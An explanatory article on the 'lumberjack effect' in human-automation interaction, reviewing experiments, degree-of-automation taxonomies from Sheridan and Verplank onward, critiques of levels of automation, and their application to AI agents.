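# The trade-off between routine performance and failure recovery in automated systems

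## What the trade-off says and where it came from

Automation means giving a machine some part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Few automated systems run unattended. A pilot watches the autopilot, a plant operator watches the control system, and each is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. The routine-failure trade-off is a claim from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The claim is that as the machine does more of the task, performance improves and the person's workload falls while the machine works properly, but the person copes worse when it fails. Researchers also call this the lumberjack effect. If the claim is true, choosing the right amount of automation requires considering failures as well as routine operation.

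Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) showed the pattern in an experiment with a simulated robotic arm, which Wickens (2021) described in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA. Operators had to move a payload past hazards to a target, using three camera views to locate the arm. In one version they steered by hand. In another, a guidance line on the display showed the correct path. In the most automated version, an autopilot moved the arm along that line. Participants practised for several hours with automation that never erred, then did seven trials. When nothing failed, each increase in automation reduced tracking errors and shortened missions.

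On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates. The orange line led into the table, the autopilot followed it, and the warning that should have signalled a nearby hazard also failed. Operators steering by hand were given wrong coordinates too, to keep the comparison fair. Wickens counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone, and the autopilot did worst. The guidance line, however, did only slightly worse than steering by hand, which limits how strongly the general claim can be stated.

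### The four predictions

The guidance line and the autopilot differ in what researchers call degree of automation, a ranking of systems by how much of the work they take over. An aircraft collision aid that displays all nearby traffic ranks low on it, and one that orders the pilot to climb ranks high. In their 2020 article, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe what should happen as the degree of automation goes up. It comes to four predictions:

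1. Routine performance improves.
2. Workload falls.
3. Situation awareness declines.
4. Failure performance worsens.

The terms have fairly exact meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | How well person and machine together do the task while the automation works as intended | Mission time and tracking error on the arm's first six trials |
| Failure performance | How well the task goes when the automation stops, errs or meets a case it cannot handle | Whether the arm stays off the table on trial seven |
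| Return-to-manual performance | Failure performance after a complete breakdown, when the person must do the task by hand | Steering the arm unaided after the autopilot goes dead |
| Situation awareness | A person's grasp of the system's current state, what it means and what will happen next | An air traffic controller, asked in mid-task, knows which of two aircraft is higher |
| Workload | The mental demand of a task, measured by ratings or by performance on a second task | A heavily loaded pilot reacts late to an unrelated signal |
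| Complacency | Checking automation less than its reliability warrants | A crew stops watching engine thrust because the autopilot has always coped |
| Automation bias | Following wrong automated advice (a commission error) or missing what the automation did not flag (an omission error) | A controller accepts advice to climb that sends one aircraft towards another |

People often confuse the last two. In slides for the National Academies, Wickens says that complacent people stop monitoring the process, while people showing automation bias do what the machine recommends without looking at the data behind it. By these definitions, an operator who steers along the wrong orange line shows automation bias, and one who fails to watch as the autopilot runs into the table is complacent.

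Wickens and colleagues treat the third prediction, lost awareness, as the link between automation's benefits and its harms. On their account, people recover poorly from a failure because they had already lost track of the system while it was running well. But any of the four predictions can hold without the others, so a study that finds one has not shown the rest. For example, someone might use the attention that automation frees to watch the system more carefully, in which case workload would fall but awareness would not.

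### Controllers against monitors

By the 1970s, computers had taken over many of the pilot's traditional jobs. The experiments behind the trade-off began with a simpler question, which was whether a person flying an aircraft would notice a malfunction sooner than a person watching an autopilot fly it. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, framed this as a design choice between having the human operate the controls and having the human supervise an automatic controller.

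Early experiments disagreed about whether people detect failures faster when they control a system or when they only monitor it. In an experiment by Young, people had to detect sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls, and those who only watched took two to five times as long as those in control. But in the simulated low-visibility approaches of Ephrath and Curry (1977), *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, pilots detected a failure significantly faster on an axis that the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying themselves. Workload was lowest when the pilot only monitored. Gawron (2019), reviewing this literature in *Is Something Wrong?*, reports that workload rose with automation in that study, but Ephrath and Curry's own abstract contradicts this. Gawron also reports that the 15 professional pilots missed failures only on axes they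 were controlling by hand.

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, tried to resolve the conflict. Five students in flight training either tracked a moving target with a cursor or watched an autopilot do it. The experimenters adjusted the autopilot for each student so that it tracked about as accurately as that student did. Occasionally, the cursor's response to control changed abruptly, and the student had to pull a trigger when they noticed. All five noticed the change faster when they were doing the tracking themselves.

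The five participants were also less accurate when controlling than when monitoring. Wickens and Kessel call the difference slight, and it is on their combined measure, which takes false alarms into account. The difference looks bigger in raw detections. With no second task, participants caught on average about 48 per cent of the changes when controlling and about 69 per cent when monitoring. Five people provide weak evidence either way, but "controllers detect failures better" overstates the result.

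Their explanation of why the two roles differ has held up better than the numbers. To notice a fault, a person needs to know how the system normally behaves and what it is doing now. Someone at the controls knows their own inputs and sees the system's response, so they have a sharper sense of its normal behavior. They can also feel their own hand starting to work differently. But steering takes attention, and a controller who adapts smoothly to a fault removes the visible error that would have revealed it, so controllers are not guaranteed to detect faults better. Wickens and Kessel suspected that workload explained the conflict with Ephrath's results, so they added a second tracking task. It hurt detection in both roles by about the same amount, and controllers stayed faster.

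A later experiment with 18 participants gave clearer results. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) found that people controlling the system detected failures both faster and more accurately than people monitoring it. People who had first learned to control the system were then better at monitoring it, but practice at monitoring did not improve controlling. Gawron reports that the two researchers also removed the joystick's resistance, expecting detection to suffer, and it did not. This weakens the explanation that controllers do better because they can feel the system's behavior through the stick.

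Gawron calls the research sparse and contradictory, and cites a reconciliation that the engineer William Rouse proposed in 1981. Rouse suggested that controlling helps if it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, it only adds work. This fits the results fairly well, since landing an aircraft in poor visibility is much harder than following a dot.

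These experiments also tested a narrower claim than the modern one, because they mostly measured how well people noticed a failure, which is only the first step in recovering from it. In the Illinois tracking studies, the controlled system changed, but the autopilot never failed. The distinction between a fault in the controlled system and a fault in the automation came up again forty years later in the argument over a nuclear control-room study.

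### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that most influenced later thinking came from outside this line of experiments. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) looked mainly at industrial process plants. She observed that designers consider operators unreliable and try to remove them, but still leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. Those tasks usually include taking over when things go wrong.

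Bainbridge argued that an operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill, knowledge of the process, and a current picture of the plant. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target, and an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. People build up knowledge of the process by using that knowledge and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would lack them. To get a current picture of the plant, operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift and get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

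She sees problems with monitoring too. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't fix this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that operators cannot check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

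Bainbridge's best-known conclusion is therefore that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the largest investment in training. This is close to a claim about degree, since the operator's difficulty grows as the automation improves. But Bainbridge was reasoning from plant experience and other people's studies, and she did not measure how much difficulty each increment of automation adds. In one study she cites, which runs counter to the prediction about workload, computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

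### From whether to how much

Comparing a person with an autopilot to a person without one cannot show whether the damage grows gradually or arrives all at once, because the comparison covers only two levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described intermediate levels in 1978, but few experimenters built several automated versions of the same task and compared them until the 1990s. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the work that a machine supports. The modern ranking combines level and stage.

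Wickens and his co-authors introduced the name "lumberjack effect" in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Just as a taller tree falls harder, automation that helps more when it works does more harm to performance when it fails.

The image is memorable but slightly misleading, because a taller tree falls further even if it lands on the same ground. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest aid raises routine performance to 80 out of 100, an ambitious one raises it to 95, and people score 60 when either fails. The drop is bigger with the ambitious aid (35 points against 20), but people perform equally well during the failure. The fourth prediction is the stronger claim that people score lower during the failure itself when the aid is more ambitious, say 45 with the ambitious aid and 60 with the modest one.

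### A strong and a weak reading

"The trade-off" refers to two different claims. F(d) denotes average performance during a failure at degree of automation d, where d = 0 means doing the task by hand.

- **Weak:** F(d) < F(0) for some systems and some values of d. Automation sometimes leaves people worse prepared than if they had been doing the work all along.
- **Strong:** F(d₂) < F(d₁) whenever d₂ is higher than d₁. Every added step of automation costs something on failure.

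Wickens's talk makes two claims as separate steps of one argument. The first is that people sometimes cope badly when automation fails, and the second is that these problems get worse as the degree of automation rises. He lists accidents such as Three Mile Island and the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco. These are evidence for the first claim but not the second, because no comparable crew faced the same emergency with somewhat less automation.

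The robotic arm results fall between the two readings. The autopilot made failures worse, as both require. The guidance line improved routine work and barely worsened performance on failure, which counts against the strong reading if "every step" is taken literally. The results would better fit a curve in which performance on failure stays flat at first and then drops. Designers could then automate up to the drop with almost no loss when the automation fails. Wickens, the main proponent of the strong claim, holds it only with other things equal. He hopes for what he calls a "free lunch", in which clearer displays of what the automation is doing reduce the harm from failures without giving up the routine gains.

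Whether a result refutes the trade-off also depends on how the claim is read. Jamieson and Skraaning have objected that most experiments in the meta-analysis took place in laboratories, largely with students, and their own study of professional crews in a nuclear control-room simulator did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues dispute that study's design but accept that it is still unclear how far the effect extends to complex real work. Taken at face value, such a null result would refute the strong claim if it is meant as a universal law. If the strong claim is about averages across many systems, the result is one contrary case to weigh against the others. The weak claim is only that the trade-off sometimes occurs, so a single exception does not refute it.

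## How systems are ranked as more or less automated

To find out whether people cope worse when more automated systems fail, researchers first need to know which systems are more automated. An autopilot that moves a robotic arm is clearly more automated than a guidance line on a display. The ranking is less obvious when two systems do different parts of a job. For example, one program might diagnose a fault and leave the repair to the operator, while another offers a choice of repairs without a diagnosis.

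### Ten ways to share one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale describes ten ways for a person and a computer to share a single decision:

1. The person does everything up to handing the chosen action to the machine.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
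3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job, then tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
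9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the person.
10. The computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) traces these levels to five verbs that Sheridan and Verplank assigned to either the person or the computer: gets, selects, approves, starts and tells. The verbs describe different aspects of the task. Between levels 4 and 5, the computer takes over carrying out the action, while between levels 7 and 9 only its reporting changes. The scale also starts late in the task, when someone is already working out options, so it has no clear place for a smoke detector, which watches for smoke but makes no decisions.

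### Ten combinations of four functions

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided a task into four functions: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
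| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
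| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy names ten of the 81 combinations that are possible when each of four functions can be assigned in three ways. They were interested in the intermediate levels, which they hoped would keep operators involved enough to take over. They meant the taxonomy to apply to piloting, air traffic control, manufacturing and remote manipulation, where people pursue several goals at once with little time.

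The four functions go straight from watching displays to generating options. No separate function covers working out what the displayed information means, which is often the hardest part of handling a fault.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided tasks into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. A machine can support each stage to a different extent.

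Take a hospital patient who receives insulin through a pump. Someone has to measure the patient's blood sugar, work out where it is heading, choose a dose and set the pump. A machine could help with each of these, at a lower or a higher level:

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Measures blood sugar when the nurse asks | Measures continuously and sounds an alarm outside the safe range |
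| Information analysis | Draws the recent trend | Predicts dangerously low blood sugar within the hour |
| Action selection | Lists several reasonable doses | Names one dose |
| Action implementation | Prepares the pump setting for the nurse to confirm | Changes the pump's rate |

The levels are largely independent. A hospital could automate the prediction and leave the dose to a doctor, or have the doctor make the diagnosis and let software choose the dose from it. Giving a system four levels is therefore more accurate than placing it on a single list of ten, but anyone ranking systems has to combine the four.

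### From stages and levels to degree of automation

The researchers behind the 2014 meta-analysis needed a ranking that would work across experiments with very different tasks. They combined stages and levels into degree of automation, using three postulates. With everything else equal:

1. A higher level is more automation.
2. A later stage is more automation.
3. As a consequence, higher levels at a greater number of stages are more automation.

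These ranking rules are conventions about what "more automated" means, and no experiment established them. The researchers defended them by saying that others in the field already seemed to rank systems this way.

They distinguished four kinds of comparison between two systems. A grid of aircraft collision aids from Wickens's NASA talk, which reduces the four stages to two for simplicity, happens to contain an example of each:

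| | Assessing the situation | Deciding what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Higher level | Display only the aircraft most likely to be a threat | Order the pilot to climb |
| Lower level | Display all nearby aircraft | Offer "climb or turn left" |

Two systems in the same column differ only in level ("pure levels"), and the higher one is more automated. For example, the aid that picks out the most likely threat is more automated than the one that displays all the traffic. Two systems in the same row differ only in stage ("pure stages"), and the one further right is more automated, so offering manoeuvres counts as more automation than displaying the traffic. A system that is both higher and further right is also clearly more automated, and the researchers call this combined change "aggregation".

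The postulates do not determine which of two systems is more automated when one works at an earlier stage but a higher level than the other. This case is called a "confound". An example is the aid that displays only the most likely threat, compared with the aid that offers two manoeuvres. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis made a comparison like this, so the researchers could rank every system they needed to. Designers choosing between real products may have to compare systems that the postulates cannot rank.

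### The ranking as a rule

The ranking can also be written as a dominance relation. Let a₁ to a₄ be system A's levels at the four stages, and b₁ to b₄ be system B's. Then B is more automated than A if

bᵢ ≥ aᵢ at every stage i, and bᵢ > aᵢ at one stage or more.

Here are three possible insulin systems, with 0 for no automation at a stage, 1 for the lower level and 2 for the higher:

| System | Acquisition | Analysis | Selection | Implementation |
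|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend monitor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose lister | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forecaster | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The dose lister is more automated than the trend monitor because it matches it at every stage except selection, where it exceeds it. The forecaster is also more automated than the trend monitor because its analysis is more automated. But the dose lister and the forecaster cannot be ranked against each other, since each is more automated than the other at one stage.

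Adding up the numbers doesn't show which system is more automated. Both total 4, but calling that a tie assumes that a step in analysis counts as much as a step in selection. The dose lister scores higher, 5 to 4, if selection counts double, while the forecaster scores higher, 6 to 5, if analysis does. The definition of degree of automation doesn't determine the weights.

The dominance rule is slightly stricter than the second postulate. Most systems that automate a later stage also keep the automation at earlier stages, and the two can disagree only about systems that don't. Applied to the four functions in Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy, the dominance rule orders 42 of the 45 pairs of levels, leaving open 3 and 4, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8. The second postulate would put level 8 above level 7, because two changes that each count as more automation turn the rigid system of level 7 into level 8.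 The first moves the full automation from generating options to selecting one, which is a later function. The second lets the computer share in generating options again. The other two pairs stay open under both rules, so the levels in a numbered list can't always be fully ranked from less to more automated.

### What a ranking cannot support

Degree of automation is an ordinal scale, so it ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are. The step from a trend monitor to a dose lister might be much smaller or much larger than the step from a dose lister to a fully automatic pump.

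A ranking gives the order of systems but not the distances between them, so a curve plotted against it has no definite shape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score 80, 75 and 50 when three increasingly automated systems fail. If the systems are plotted at positions 1, 2 and 3, the scores fall gently and then steeply. If they are plotted at positions 1, 2 and 10, the scores fall by 5 points per unit and then by only about 3, so the decline seems to level off. Both plots keep the systems in the same order, and the scale gives no reason to prefer either. The 2014 researchers accepted that their ranks could not show whether the trade-off is linear.

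Some findings hold however the steps in the ranking are spaced, such as that scores get worse with each step, or that two systems produce equal scores on failure. So it is meaningful that when the robotic arm's guidance line failed, performance was almost as good as with manual steering. But a designer cannot use the ranking to work out how much automation could be added to the guidance line before performance on failure drops.

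The scale also cannot establish that "medium" automation is best. An experiment can show which of its systems did best on some measure, but which system counts as medium depends on what other systems the experimenters included. The guidance line is in the middle if the study also tests manual steering and an autopilot, but it is the lowest if a second, more advanced autopilot replaces manual steering. An intermediate level of automation also does not always produce intermediate results. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people did worse when they generated options jointly with the computer than when either they or the computer generated them alone.

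### Do levels help designers?

In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to whether these classifications are useful. David Kaber, who had helped create one of the taxonomies, wrote the lead article. According to EE World, an engineering news site, he noted several criticisms of levels of automation, including that they do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and that they address the wrong design question. He was also concerned that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results, and that models based on how people process information might not describe operators of complex systems.

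Kaber wanted to repair the framework by attaching a detailed description of human responses to each level, a proposal he summarises in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). His example was the scale of driving automation from SAE, an engineering standards body. For each level, designers could look up the likely effects on the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness, both in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

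Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, thought the framework might be beyond repair. They argue that Kaber's look-up tables would need large amounts of human performance data for each new design. They quote a 1985 warning that such data did not exist and probably never would, and they see little change since. They also doubt that finer categories would help. They suspect that a concept is at fault if decades of work on it have not produced reliable predictions.

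Critics' most concrete evidence against levels of automation comes from people who tried to use them. A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, and the possible combinations do not form a single hierarchy. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, said that a technical group had studied both the 1978 and the 1999 scales over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the concept useful, and nobody did. The society's encyclopedia, PetroWiki, still describes the 1978 scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, as the most comprehensive one.

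A silent room is weak evidence, but the airlines' experience is stronger because it shows the confound from the collision-aid grid occurring in daily work. An aircraft with the autopilot on and the automatic throttle off is neither more nor less automated than one with the reverse. The dominance rule correctly leaves the two unranked, but a rule that so often gives no ranking is of little use to an airline that wanted a simple policy. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipate the obvious fix, a separate hierarchy for each stage or function, but worry that it would describe one situation after another without yielding general predictions.

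They also object to what the framework leaves out. When they worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many small automated agents or with a single one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation. Designers can't make those choices from a ranking of how much work the machine does, but that is a better reason to use other tools as well than to discard the ranking.

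Wickens (2017) defends the framework in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that both simplifying and elaborating the degree-of-automation model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. On Kaber's reading, Wickens wants these changes partly because people's responses do not change smoothly from one level to the next. For example, they may change abruptly when a system goes from showing information to recommending an action. The two-stage grid in Wickens's later talk simplifies the model to four cells, which leaves only six pairs of systems to compare, and five of them have a clear order. The remaining pair is still a confound, and the grid omits all differences within each cell.

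Sheridan, whose scale started this debate, was more pessimistic than either side. He wrote that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable, and that designing large systems would remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error" (quoted in EE World). Kaber took a middle position. In his 2019 slides, he recommends using levels and degrees of automation alongside newer methods in the early concept phase, then returning to degree of automation in detailed design to look for arrangements that help people cope with failures.

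Much of the disagreement is about what the framework is for. Researchers can use degree of automation to describe what an experiment compared whenever one system dominates another. Designers want it to predict how people will perform with a new system, but a definition cannot do that. Experiments are needed to test whether the predictions hold.

### Ranking an AI agent

All of these scales predate AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search and software. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) applies stages and levels to AI decision aids. A program that only asks the user questions to prompt reflection is near the bottom of its spectrum. Systems that present evidence for and against each hypothesis without recommending anything are further up, followed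 by systems that recommend a decision and finally systems that make it.

An agent can go through all four stages in a single run. If a company asks one to repair a failing website, the agent might search the error logs, work out the cause, choose a fix, change the code and publish it. On the three-point scale used for the insulin systems, its profile is (2, 2, 2, 2). A chatbot that reads the same logs, finds the cause and lists possible fixes for an engineer to apply would score (2, 2, 1, 0). The agent ranks as more automated because it equals the chatbot on the first two stages and scores higher on the last two. An agent that prepares the fix but waits for approval before publishing falls between them, at (2, 2, 2, 1).

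Agents are harder to compare, partly because a run contains many decisions and Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes one at a time. The agent that waits for approval is at level 5 for publishing the fix. But it was at level 7 or higher when it decided which logs to read and which explanations to drop, and an engineer who approves the final change may know nothing about those choices. The agent's degree of automation therefore depends on whether the scale is applied to the run as a whole or to the steps within it.

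An agent's level can also change during a run. It might work alone for an hour, stop to ask a question, and then have the engineer take over part of the task. According to Kaber's summary, Neelam Naikar objected in the 2018 special issue that levels describe who does each task but not who can do it. This matters more for agents than for a fixed autopilot, because the same agent can do nearly all of a task or very little of it, depending on what the user asks.

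The formal profile may also differ from what people do in practice. Holmberg and colleagues argue that designers often automate a person's decision when they meant to support it, because the person starts from the system's answer and has to reason backwards. An engineer who approves every change without reading it is working with a (2, 2, 2, 2) system, whatever the design documents specify.

Finally, the scale does not distinguish between agents at the top. Two agents that search, analyse, decide and act without approval have the same profile, even if one works for five minutes and the other for a day, or if one can edit a single file and the other can transfer money. These differences would matter a great deal to someone who has to step in after a failure. An experiment that compares agents by degree of automation would therefore also need to control, or at least report, how long they run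 and what they have permission to do.

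## How help in normal running turns into a loss when automation fails

The usual explanation for the trade-off is that when a machine takes over part of the work, the operator turns some of their attention to something else. They check the automated task less often, so their knowledge of its state goes out of date. When the automation fails, they notice late, take longer to find out what is wrong, or do the wrong thing.

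A driver whose car steers itself has little to do, and might answer a message and only glance at the road for ten seconds. If roadworks have covered the lane markings and the car starts to drift, the driver first has to find out where it is heading, which someone who had been steering would already know.

Researchers can measure each link separately, and each link can break:

| Link | Common measures | What would break it |
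|---|---|---|
| The machine takes over work, which frees attention | Workload ratings; performance on a second task | Supervising the machine takes as much effort as doing the work |
| The freed attention goes elsewhere | Time spent on a second task; asking people what they were thinking about | The operator spends it on the automated task |
| The operator samples the automated task less | Eye tracking; counts of the readings an operator calls up | The operator keeps checking anyway |
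| Situation awareness falls | Freezing the simulation and asking about its current state | A few glances are enough to keep up |
| The operator handles the failure badly | Time to notice, time to diagnose, performance after taking over | An alarm makes the failure obvious, or the right response is simple |

A chain this long passes on very little unless its links are strong. Suppose a change of one standard deviation at any step produces a change of r standard deviations at the next. If the links are linear and there is no other route, the effect of automation on recovery is r⁵ standard deviations. With r = 0.5 at every link, that is about 0.03, far too small for an experiment with a few dozen people to detect. With r = 0.8, it is about 0.33. So if automation makes recovery much worse, either every link is strong or some of the harm takes a shorter route.

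### Whether automation frees attention

Someone who hands a task to a machine usually gets the new task of supervising it, so they may not have attention to spare. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants to examine this in cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver must keep watching. About half of the studies were on real roads and half in simulators.

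They expressed each result as a standardised mean change, which is roughly the difference between the two ways of driving divided by how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.5 a medium one. Here, a positive number means driving by hand was more demanding.

| Workload measure | Standardised mean change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
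| Drivers' own ratings | 0.23 | −0.04 to 0.49 |
| Physiological measures, such as heart rate | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 |
| Behavioural measures, mostly reaction times | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 |

On average, partial automation did not measurably reduce workload. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, but they think the unpublished results showed no difference, so including them would not support the prediction.

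Most of these studies had drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and drivers were slightly slower to respond when the car was partly driving itself. Researchers normally take a slow response as a sign that the driver is busy, which would suggest that partial automation made drivers busier, not less busy. But the result is hard to interpret, because an under-occupied driver whose mind has drifted would be slow too. Other measures conflict even within a single experiment. In a simulator study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues (2017), one of those Vasta and Biondi reviewed, 20 people rated manual driving as more mentally demanding. But their brains responded more strongly to unexpected sounds while they drove manually, which researchers usually take to mean that they had more capacity to spare.

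This is a fairly hard test of the trade-off's second prediction, because drivers must keep supervising partial automation. A machine that needed no supervision might reduce workload much more. The comparison also covers only manual and partly automated driving, so it cannot show whether workload keeps falling as the degree of automation rises. The first link may also appear only after people gain experience with a system. In a study of 16 drivers by Stapel and colleagues (2019), only those with experience of such systems rated automated driving as less demanding. Laboratory participants using a system for the first time may be too busy learning to supervise it to have spare attention.

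### Where the freed attention goes

The drivers' ratings varied a lot between studies, and a second task may explain why. In five studies, people had a second task both when driving manually and when using the automation, and they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding, with a change of 0.58. In the twelve studies without a second task, the change was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Vasta and Biondi thought of this comparison after seeing that the ratings varied, and five studies are not many. Still, the result makes sense, because people may not notice that they have spare attention until something else needs it.

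The eye-tracking results are clearer. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors (a change of 0.62) and more at the instrument panel and other places. Unlike the workload results, these showed no sign of publication bias. Drivers therefore monitored the automated task less even though their average workload had not fallen, which is odd if automation has this effect only by lowering workload.

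Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers regulate their own workload. When driving gets too easy, they look for something else to do until they are comfortably occupied, much as people pick up their phones at a red light. A workload measure would then reflect the total demand from driving and everything else, which stays about the same. But whether help in normal running turns into a loss when automation fails depends on how drivers divide their attention between driving and other activities, and that can change a great deal while the total does not. If this is right, flat workload scores are poor evidence that a supervisor is still paying attention.

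However, drivers on real roads did not clearly do more with their phones, radios and so on when the automation was on. The increase was only 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero. Drivers did slightly more across all studies, but mostly because of a large increase in three simulator samples.

Some of the attention may go to thoughts unrelated to the task, which would produce no visible second activity. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews research on this possibility. In an experiment by Casner and Schooler, described in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), eighteen airline pilots flew a simulator. When everything went as planned, 21 per cent of the thoughts they reported were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7 per cent when it did not. The experiment compared uneventful flights with eventful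 ones, so it doesn't show that automation causes the mind to wander, although automation that works well does make flights less eventful.

Mind wandering also limits eye tracking, because a person can look straight at a display and take in nothing. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) treats disengaging from a supervisory task and becoming less vigilant at it as separate states, each with its own pattern of eye movements. Counting glances at the road would not distinguish these two states.

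People can also keep their freed attention on the automated task, and then it doesn't lead to a loss when the automation fails. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, had people deal with faults in a simulated spacecraft system that controls the cabin's atmosphere. At a low level of automation, a computerised guide helped them look for the fault. At higher levels, the software advised them on what to do and could also carry out the recovery. Records of what information people sampled showed that operators who no longer had to carry out the recovery used their time to investigate the fault.

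Lorenz and colleagues concluded that designers worried about operators' awareness don't always have to choose less automation. Automation that carries out the actions can help operators understand a fault, provided the display makes the relevant information easy to find. But the operators in their study investigated faults while the automation was working reliably. The study is therefore good evidence that operators can put freed attention back into the task, but weaker evidence about how well they cope once the automation is gone.

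### What happened when experimenters varied the level

The fourth link, from automation to awareness, has the most direct experimental evidence, and the results conflict.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. They compared five arrangements:

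1. The person decided and acted alone.
2. The system made suggestions, but the person decided and acted.
3. The system decided and acted if the person agreed.
4. The system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The system did everything.

When the expert system failed, people with low awareness also took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Gawron reports that the percentage of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation.

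This result supports the chain less well than it seems to, because participants had no second task and so no obvious distraction. Endsley and Kiris thought the "most likely" cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route works through the options and remembers them, while someone who reads the system's choice may look at the same screen for just as long and retain less. If so, the loss would bypass the second and third links and affect even an attentive supervisor, and a designer could not fix it just by removing distractions.

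Endsley and Kaber's 1999 paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested the ten levels in their taxonomy and reported a different result. An early report by Kaber and Endsley describes the experiment. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for letting them reach the centre, and there were always too many to eliminate them all. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation stopped three times, at random moments, and the student worked by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

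The levels of automation differed only on the questions about what the situation meant. Students answered these best when the computer chose the next target or shared the choice, which includes full automation. They did better than students who controlled everything by hand, and their workload was lower. Awareness therefore improved when the computer took over work, the opposite of what the chain predicts. One plausible reason is that the students had only the boxes to turn their freed attention to.

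Recovery followed a different pattern. Students took longest to regain control, and dealt with the fewest boxes by hand, after working at Batch Processing (level 3) and Automated Decision Making (level 8). At level 3, the student chose targets and queued them for the computer. At level 8, the computer chose the targets, which were also queued in advance. Kaber and Endsley think that queueing made people concentrate on upcoming targets and neglect what was happening now, including the fact that the computer had stopped.

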